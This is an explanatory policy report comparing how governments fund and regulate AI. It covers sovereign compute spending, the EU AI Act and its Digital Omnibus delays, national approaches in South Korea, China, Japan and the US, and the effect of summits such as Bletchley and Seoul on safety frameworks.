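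In January 2025, the US president issued an executive order directing the departments of Defense, Energy and the Interior to lease federal land to companies for large AI data centres, and officials to speed up permits and grid connections. In return, the companies had to meet conditions on clean energy, security and working standards. The government might earn money from the leases, so the support mainly saves companies time.

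Tax breaks are even harder to count. If a state exempts a data centre from sales tax on its chips, the exemption may not appear in the budget at all, because the state never receives the money. The company still benefits as much as it would from a grant of the same size.

### Spending to depend less on other countries

Many of these programmes share a motive that governments call *AI sovereignty*. Stanford HAI defines it as a state's ability to make its own decisions about how people develop, use and govern AI on its territory. In practice, the money mostly goes to computers inside the country, and sometimes to models in its own languages, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's Alia.

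Governments mainly fear that another country could cut off their access to computing, for instance with export controls on chips or during a political dispute, and that foreign authorities could read their data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from companies headquartered in the US even if the data is stored abroad. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that such laws threaten Canada's control over its own data.

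Most countries fill their sovereign data centres with foreign chips. South Korea does too, although one of the president's leading strategists wants the country to control every part of its AI systems, according to Chatham House. The government's 2027 proposal includes 3.9 trillion won for Nvidia chips, but only 20 billion won for making Korean AI chips work well with AI models and services. This comparison leaves out the 90 billion won the government also proposed for a complete system built on Korean AI chips, and 2.6 trillion won for a special semiconductor account. Even so, Korea will depend on Nvidia for its largest models for years.

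Supporters can reply that dependence comes in degrees. If the US banned exports of AI chips to South Korea tomorrow, the GPUs already in Korean data centres would keep working, while Korean users could lose access to a data centre in Texas the same day. The ban would do more harm each year as the chips aged and spare parts ran out. Buying foreign chips therefore gives a country time to adapt, but less independence than the word "sovereignty" suggests.

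Legal access to data depends more on who runs the computers than on who made the chips. The CLOUD Act applies to a data centre in Seoul run by an American cloud company, but largely doesn't reach one run by a Korean company, even if all its chips come from Nvidia. This is a problem for the many countries that have invited US companies to help build their national infrastructure. OpenAI, for example, has Stargate partnerships in the UAE, the UK, India, South Korea, Norway and Argentina. Depending on the contract, such a country may get computers on its own soil without much more control over them. Saudi Arabia has the same problem with China, because its government uses cloud services from Huawei.

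The British government has accepted that it can't meet all its computing needs at home. Its plan distinguishes between computers that the state owns or allocates, private computers in the UK, and partners' computers abroad. Chatham House thinks that a fully British system would be neither practical nor affordable. A sensible government would keep its most sensitive work, such as defence, on computers that it controls and rent the rest wherever it is cheapest. This costs far less than replacing every foreign supplier, and it protects the work for which losing access would do the most damage.

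Japan combines both approaches. It has made deals with Nvidia that are meant to support Japanese innovation and keep data under Japanese control, partly because it hopes AI will make up for some of the decline in its workforce. It also entered a $1 billion partnership with the US Energy Department in June 2026, according to GovCon Wire.

### The main amounts compared

The amounts below are at different stages and cover different things, so they cannot be used to rank the countries. "Voted" means parliament has approved the budget.

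| Country | Main channel | Amount | Period | Public share | Announced or paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Research grants | $5.05 billion | 2024 | All | Committed |
| United States | Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Not stated | All, but may include existing programmes | Announced |
| United States | Purchasing | $0.81 billion | 2024 | All | Committed |
| China | Guidance funds, investments in AI firms | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | Part; includes state-owned companies and private investors | Invested |
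| European countries, including the UK | Purchasing | $1.25 billion | 2024 | All | Awarded; some amounts are maximums |
| United Kingdom | Purchasing | $0.45 billion | 2024 | All | Awarded; some amounts are maximums |
| South Korea | AI budget of all ministries | 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) | 2026 | All | Voted |
| South Korea | Science ministry's AI budget | 9.4 trillion won ($7.1 billion) | 2027 | All | Voted |
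| South Korea | National Growth Fund | More than 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) | Five years | 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget | Announced |
| Japan | National AI plan | $6.3 billion | Five years | Not broken down | Announced |
| United Arab Emirates | Investment in AI infrastructure | $200 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Announced |

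## The main regulatory approaches and where each applies

Most countries mix several approaches to regulating AI, but their main approaches differ widely. The EU and South Korea each have one broad law with binding duties. China makes companies register public AI services and controls what those services may show. Japan's main AI law mostly promotes the technology. The UK, India and Singapore rely on their existing regulators, who issue guidance. In the US, the binding rules come mostly from the states, and the federal government has been trying to override them for a year.

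### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Below these are *high-risk* systems, which companies may sell only if they meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. For some other systems, companies only have to disclose the use of AI, for instance by marking generated images. The Act imposes no specific duties for most AI systems, such as spam filters.

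General-purpose models do not fit these tiers, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their developers, with further duties if a model carries systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If a company builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the company for the tool. OpenAI's duties have applied since August 2025, but the company's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

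That gap is so long because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The technical standards that show companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and so were the national arrangements for checking compliance. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), these delays made compliance harder than expected. The table combines the original timetable, from Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, with the new dates in Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

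| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bans on particular practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
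| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, is nearly right to conclude that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. But since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support this.

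The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk tier. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that merely makes a machine more convenient no longer qualifies. The Commission can limit the high-risk requirements where product law already protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to adopt the details, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

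The new bans are stricter on companies than on users. A user breaks them only by setting out to make such material. A company breaks them by selling a system meant to produce it, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly does so because the company has not taken reasonable precautions. An ordinary image generator therefore remains legal if it has adequate safeguards.

The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It now also has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. One office can therefore deal with both ChatGPT and the model it runs on. How well this works will depend on staffing, and the Omnibus only calls for the Commission to provide enough staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their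 recent safety incidents. Several campaign groups want it to follow up using its full powers, including fines.

The main argument for a broad law is that it covers risks no existing regulator is responsible for and gives companies one set of rules for 27 countries. The main argument against it is that it takes years to put into practice while the technology keeps changing. The late standards support this objection, although they delayed the high-risk rules and not the duties on general-purpose models.

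Supporters also hope that EU rules will improve AI products elsewhere, as happened with the EU's data protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe two sides of a disagreement about this. One side argues that AI is different. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the data protection law and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the fuller paperwork only to its European customers. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market is expensive. Both sides may be right, since developers can easily limit the documentation to Europe but will probably release the safer model everywhere.

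### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's Framework Act, in force since January 2026, is the only non-EU law in Schwab and colleagues' sample that places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. It also covers companies that use such models in their products. Five of the country's eight binding provisions on general-purpose AI concern risk assessment.

The Act is less specific about the worst outcomes than the EU's rules are. Its risk duties cover harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Its compute threshold for the most capable models is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two further conditions.

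The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and a government decree defines what that means. The government can therefore adjust the exemption without asking parliament to change the Act.

The Korean approach has the advantage of making developers think about risks before anyone is hurt, while limiting the extra duties to developers of the largest models. But a law with such a high threshold may apply to very few companies, and a developer can meet a general duty to assess risks without looking closely at the most serious ones.

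### China's registration and content rules

China regulates AI largely through rules on services that reach the public. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists separate Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms, for "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, and for generative AI. The generative AI rules, called the Interim Measures, have applied since August 2023. They are binding, although government departments rather than the legislature issued them. Many public chatbots need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch.

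Separate rules of this kind are quicker to write than one law for all of AI, and the authorities can examine a service before millions of people use it. The main objection is that the same procedure helps the state control what people can read. Rules for services offered to the public can also miss dangers elsewhere, such as a model with strong hacking skills that a company uses only internally.

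### Japan's promotion law

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government must draw up a national AI plan and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for developers. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them binding.

Some of these provisions still have considerable force. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update, and a company can ignore it only if it does not want to sell to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This is one person's account, but it would explain why Japan sees less need for penalties.

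Guidance is easy to revise as models improve, and companies may accept it more readily than a law. It has much less influence over a foreign developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government and doesn't care about a ministry's opinion.

### Existing regulators in the UK, India and Singapore

The UK has no general AI law. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British documents on general-purpose AI, but only the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 are binding. Neither places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and has no legal mandate. Other bodies work within their existing fields. The competition authority, for example, monitors partnerships between companies that develop large models.

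India's national AI guidelines, published in 2025, are voluntary. The only binding Indian document in the study is a set of rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, which can lose their legal protection for users' content if they fail to act. Singapore goes further than most countries in publishing practical tests. Its voluntary AI Verify toolkit lists specific technical attacks that developers can try on their own systems.

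Non-binding guidance works best where the regulator already has power over a company. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI can expect questions at the next inspection, even though the guidance is not law. Across the study's 20 jurisdictions, 15 of the 21 provisions in financial guidance came from a regulator with this kind of power. Governments can also issue guidance much faster than they can pass laws.

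The weakness of sector-specific rules is that a banking regulator, for example, can tell a bank to stop using a faulty model but usually cannot make the developer fix it. Of the 97 provisions in these rules, only four concern evaluating the model itself, and no authority can enforce any of them.

### The United States and the dispute over state laws

The US has no general federal law that requires developers to test or report on frontier models, so the states have acted first. In 2025 they considered 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to the technology trade group CCIA in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some state rules cover frontier developers, while others cover particular uses. For example, systems already in use must comply with California's rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care by 1 January 2027.

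Many technology companies would prefer one national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complains that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do so. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth.

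Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law, but a president cannot do this by executive order alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The administration then tried to put pressure on states in other ways. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, that is meant for purposes other than building networks.

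In March 2026, the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already pre-empts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Neither the framework nor the FTC's statement changed any law, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October.

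Even so, federal pressure has affected the states. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

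Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, under pressure from a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI that the Justice Department had joined in April. The new law is lighter and relies mainly on telling people when AI has influenced an important decision about them. It takes effect in January 2027, but under a court order that the parties agreed to, the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on a request to block the law. That request is not due until 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed regulations. If the judge sided with the state on 1 March 2027, for example, Colorado could only pursue violations from 16 March onwards, even though the law had been in effect since January.

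Congress has moved towards weaker forms of pre-emption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

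After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing the bill to use "floor pre-emption", which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If Congress required developers to report an incident within 15 days, for example, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow 30. Trahan has published a summary of this change but not the full text, so it is unclear who would decide which law is more protective when each is stricter on a different point.

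WilmerHale expects no broad override of state laws, partly because Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee leading on AI, opposes one, and partly because 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in a September letter to protect those laws. The states may also become more active. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and they won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

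The best argument for leaving AI to the states is that they can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. The strongest objection is that a frontier model is the same in every state, so fifty sets of safety rules for it would add costs without adding much safety. Fiefia suggests leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. This seems sensible, but it only works if Congress passes a law on catastrophic risks. Otherwise, overriding the state laws would leave no binding rules on those risks.

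### How much of this is binding

Schwab and colleagues tried to measure how much binding law exists on general-purpose AI outside the US and China. In June and July 2026, they searched official gazettes, legal databases and government websites in twenty jurisdictions. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such models. This left 101 documents, ranging from laws in force to strategies and draft bills.

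The researchers then looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They usually counted each relevant section of a document as one provision, and recorded who had to do what and whether the document was binding. Anthropic's Claude models helped with about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Experts on each jurisdiction also reviewed the results. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (the 22 percent reported earlier) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own.

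| Country | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | Not given; three of the documents are binding |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |

South Korea has the fewest provisions in this table but is the only country in it with binding rules for model developers. The number of provisions is therefore a poor measure of how strict a country is. The 22 percent figure has the same problem, because an EU article that applies to every large developer selling in Europe and a Brazilian rule about how courts use AI each count as one provision.

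The study's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. This seems to conflict with South Korea's law, but the researchers may distinguish between assessing risks and evaluating a model. A developer might meet a duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks by reading published research and interviewing experts, without testing how well its own model can hack.

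This does not fully resolve the contradiction between the study's summary and its chapter on evaluation, which counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation duty on developers. The study does support the claims that South Korea requires developers to assess risks, and that the EU also requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. Whether South Korea requires any testing depends on how one reads Article 30. The study relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean documents, so a Korean lawyer's reading would be more useful here than the count.

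The researchers list several other limits. They studied what the documents require, not what companies or regulators do, so they could easily underestimate a country like Japan. They left out defence, national security, court rulings and most voluntary commitments by companies. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete rules.

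### Changes since 2024

Since 2024, governments have found it easier to pass binding rules on specific harms than to impose broad duties on AI companies. For example, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed its rules for high-risk AI by a year or more, but its bans on AI-made sexual abuse material took effect about four months after the law did. India and the UK also added binding rules on particular harms in 2026, but neither passed a general AI law.

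South Korea and US states such as California moved most clearly towards binding rules on developers. The EU also moved in this direction when its duties on general-purpose models took effect, though it relaxed other parts of the AI Act. The US federal government moved away from binding rules by revoking its reporting duties in January 2025, and Colorado replaced its broad law before enforcing it.

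Several countries are still undecided. Brazil's general AI bill has been in its legislature for more than three years, and Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place demanding duties on developers. Chile's bill has been pending since 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its current form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. An expert the researchers interviewed did not expect Canada to pass a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies turn AI research into products.

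## What international declarations have changed in national policy

Governments have signed a series of international texts on AI since 2023. Almost all are soft law, meaning that nobody can enforce them, but they can still change national policy. They can lead a government to set up a new institution, or prompt companies to make pledges that a legislature later writes into law. They can also give countries shared definitions and reporting forms, or signal a political direction that ministers then follow.

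It is hard to tell when a declaration has changed national policy, because governments tend to sign what they already plan to do and save announcements for summits. Comparing dates helps. If officials were working on a policy before the summit, the declaration may have sped it up or shaped it but did not start it. If many organisations act just before a deadline in the declaration, the declaration probably prompted them.

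| Text | Date | What came later | What was already under way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | An OECD reporting form for developers (2025) | US companies had made similar pledges to the White House |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Safety institutes in several countries; the International AI Safety Report | The UK had a testing taskforce; the US had just signed Order 14110 |
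| Seoul company commitments | 21 May 2024 | Nine more companies' safety frameworks; the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 (both 2025) | Three companies had frameworks; the EU had agreed its AI Act; California was debating a similar duty |
| UN Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | A UN scientific panel and an annual dialogue | UN advisers had proposed both |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | No national rule clearly based on it | The US had already revoked Order 14110 |
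| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | No national rule clearly based on it | India had published voluntary guidelines |

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that governments should work together to understand the risks. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, but the timing alone doesn't show that the declaration led to them.

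The British and US governments had both prepared their plans before anyone signed the declaration. The British prime minister announced his country's institute in a speech the week before the summit, and it grew out of a taskforce that had been recruiting researchers since the summer. President Biden signed Order 14110, which required NIST to write guidance on testing, two days before the summit. Vice President Harris then announced the US institute in London on the summit's first day. The summit may well have determined the date of the announcements and given both governments a reason to hurry.

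The declaration is more likely to have influenced the countries that started later. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within the year. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes in a network, which still exists as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But these countries may have copied the British institute rather than acted on the declaration, whose signatories promised to build up public expertise but not to found any particular body. The institutes' effect has also been limited, because almost no evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has the power to act on what it finds.

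The International AI Safety Report clearly resulted from the Bletchley summit, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. His team has published the report regularly since. It informs policy but does not require governments to adopt any.

### Seoul and the companies' safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold.

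Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks. Several of the new ones, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Some of these companies might eventually have published a framework without the pledge, but the pledge best explains why competitors released similar documents within days of each other. The pledge did not work on every company, since eight of the twenty signatories were missing from the count.

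The frameworks then entered law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. EU negotiators had settled the legal duties behind the Code, to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks, in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Those duties therefore did not come from the summit, though the Code could borrow the form of the companies' documents.

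A California state senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required a written safety protocol, in February 2024, before the Seoul commitments. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a lighter successor, SB 53, a year later. By then most leading US developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and legislators described this in the new law as an industry practice that some companies followed better than others. The Seoul commitments probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because the bill required most of these companies to continue something they had already agreed to do, but nobody can show that it would have failed without them.

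A law made this way also lets the largest companies influence what counts as normal. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports a related complaint by Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag and objected to a few Silicon Valley companies setting the standard for everyone. He has an interest in the matter because he competes with those companies, but the risk he describes is real for any rule that starts as an industry pledge.

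### How much the frameworks promise

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than to judge whether the framework commits it to anything. Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure that commitment in December 2025 by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasons and the passages they relied on.

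Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment from the existing frameworks on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
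| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy audit and oversight practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The low ceiling on scores for analysing risks may instead exist because nobody has yet worked out good methods for some of that analysis.

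Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. Most also leave the company discretion over important decisions, for example by stating that it "may consider" a pause. Several companies measure their own risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

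The wording of developers' safety frameworks matters more now that the frameworks have legal force. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to stop training at a measured threshold could clearly break that promise, while one that promised only to consider stopping could comply by discussing it. The fine may therefore encourage cautious lawyers to write vaguer frameworks, unless regulators also set standards for what a framework must contain.

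The scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could keep its commitments and still score badly, because the criteria require considerably more than the companies promised in Seoul. The researchers scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal behind the criteria, so an independent team might have chosen different criteria. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the absolute scores, because the same people applied the same criteria to all twelve.

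In 2023, leading US developers promised the White House, among other things, to test models before release and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against these commitments, using what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting weights, the average was only 17 percent. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the low score may reflect limited disclosure more than weak security, but governments can't rely much on a pledge that outsiders can't check.

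### The G7 code and shared definitions

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day that Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started as G7 chair that May. In the code, the G7 asks developers to test for risks throughout a model's life and to report publicly on what the model can do, among other things.

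Two results are easy to connect to the code. Japan put its principles for advanced AI into national guidelines for business in April 2024. In February 2025, the OECD launched a form for developers to report how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations had filled it in by that spring. Reporting is voluntary, companies answer in their own words, and no regulator checks the answers. Japan had led the drafting of the code and already preferred voluntary rules, so it may have exported its own approach rather than changed it.

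International texts have done less to give countries a common vocabulary. The G7 aimed its code at the "most advanced" systems, a reasonable description but too vague for a law that needs to identify particular companies. The EU and California then wrote their own definitions. According to research that Schwab and colleagues review, California's law relies on two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", that have no direct equivalent in the EU's. In Schwab and colleagues' own sample, three quarters of the binding documents do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mainly in strategies and guidance, where a mistaken definition has few consequences.

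### The US reversal, Paris and New Delhi

The United States had signed at Bletchley, backed the G7 code and joined the Seoul declaration, but these texts do not seem to have set a lasting political direction. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office. He did not have to withdraw from any of the declarations to do so, because none required a country to keep a reporting rule.

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK declined. In his speech at the summit, Vice President Vance promoted AI's opportunities and warned against heavy regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. Within days, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

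The UK refused to sign, but the institute continued to test frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Many countries signed without testing any models, so whether a country signed is a poor guide to its policy.

The companies' Seoul pledges survived the change of president better than the US government's own rules did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They had publicly promised to do so by a fixed date, so journalists could easily see who was late. When a government signs a declaration to "cooperate", there is no similar way to check whether it has kept its promise.

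More than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It deals largely with access to AI and its benefits, and its main initiatives are voluntary. Some leading developers also made new pledges there about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but not about severe risks. The US may have found this declaration easier to sign than the Paris statement partly because it committed countries to so little.

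Four months later, Trump signed his order on voluntary government testing before release. The order is usually attributed to alarm over Mythos, and there is no sign that the New Delhi summit prompted it. New evidence of what models can do therefore appears to have influenced US policy more than any of the summits did.

### A binding treaty with few duties for developers

The main exception to soft law is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is an organisation of European states, separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court. The convention binds countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each country can apply these duties directly to private companies or choose other measures for them.

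The convention imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models. For example, it doesn't require developers to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or to publish a safety framework. A country can therefore ratify it without changing anything for frontier developers. The Seoul commitments were not binding, but they had more effect on these companies because they specified a document and a deadline.

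The convention's reach is also uneven. Eleven countries from outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy OECD members, according to Schwab and colleagues. No African country took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both in 2025. The International AI Safety Report also came out of a non-binding text.

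The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the panel published preliminary findings a week before the first dialogue and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. Its great advantage over the G7 is that every government can take part. But the participants did not agree on the main problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention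 human rights. The statements also contained few ideas for a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace.

The most promising common theme was access to AI. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This priority makes sense for a country with few AI chips and no frontier developer, which could gain a lot from using the models. It also makes the UN process more likely to produce funding and training than testing rules.

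Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that a proposed UN fund for AI had no agreed size in July. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments not to wait until all 193 members agreed on a framework. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the first talks were due by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called it an "artificial intelligence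 intergovernmental dialogue" and said China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

This agreement could matter more for frontier models than a declaration with 80 signatures, because most of the companies that build these models are in the US and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige either country to test anything, but it could help officials in both recognise the same dangerous ability, which they would need to do before agreeing on a limit.

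The AI incident channel between the US and China was still mostly undefined when their leaders announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no start date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers, a channel that covered such incidents could keep the US from mistaking the accident for an attack, but only if China was willing to admit what had happened.

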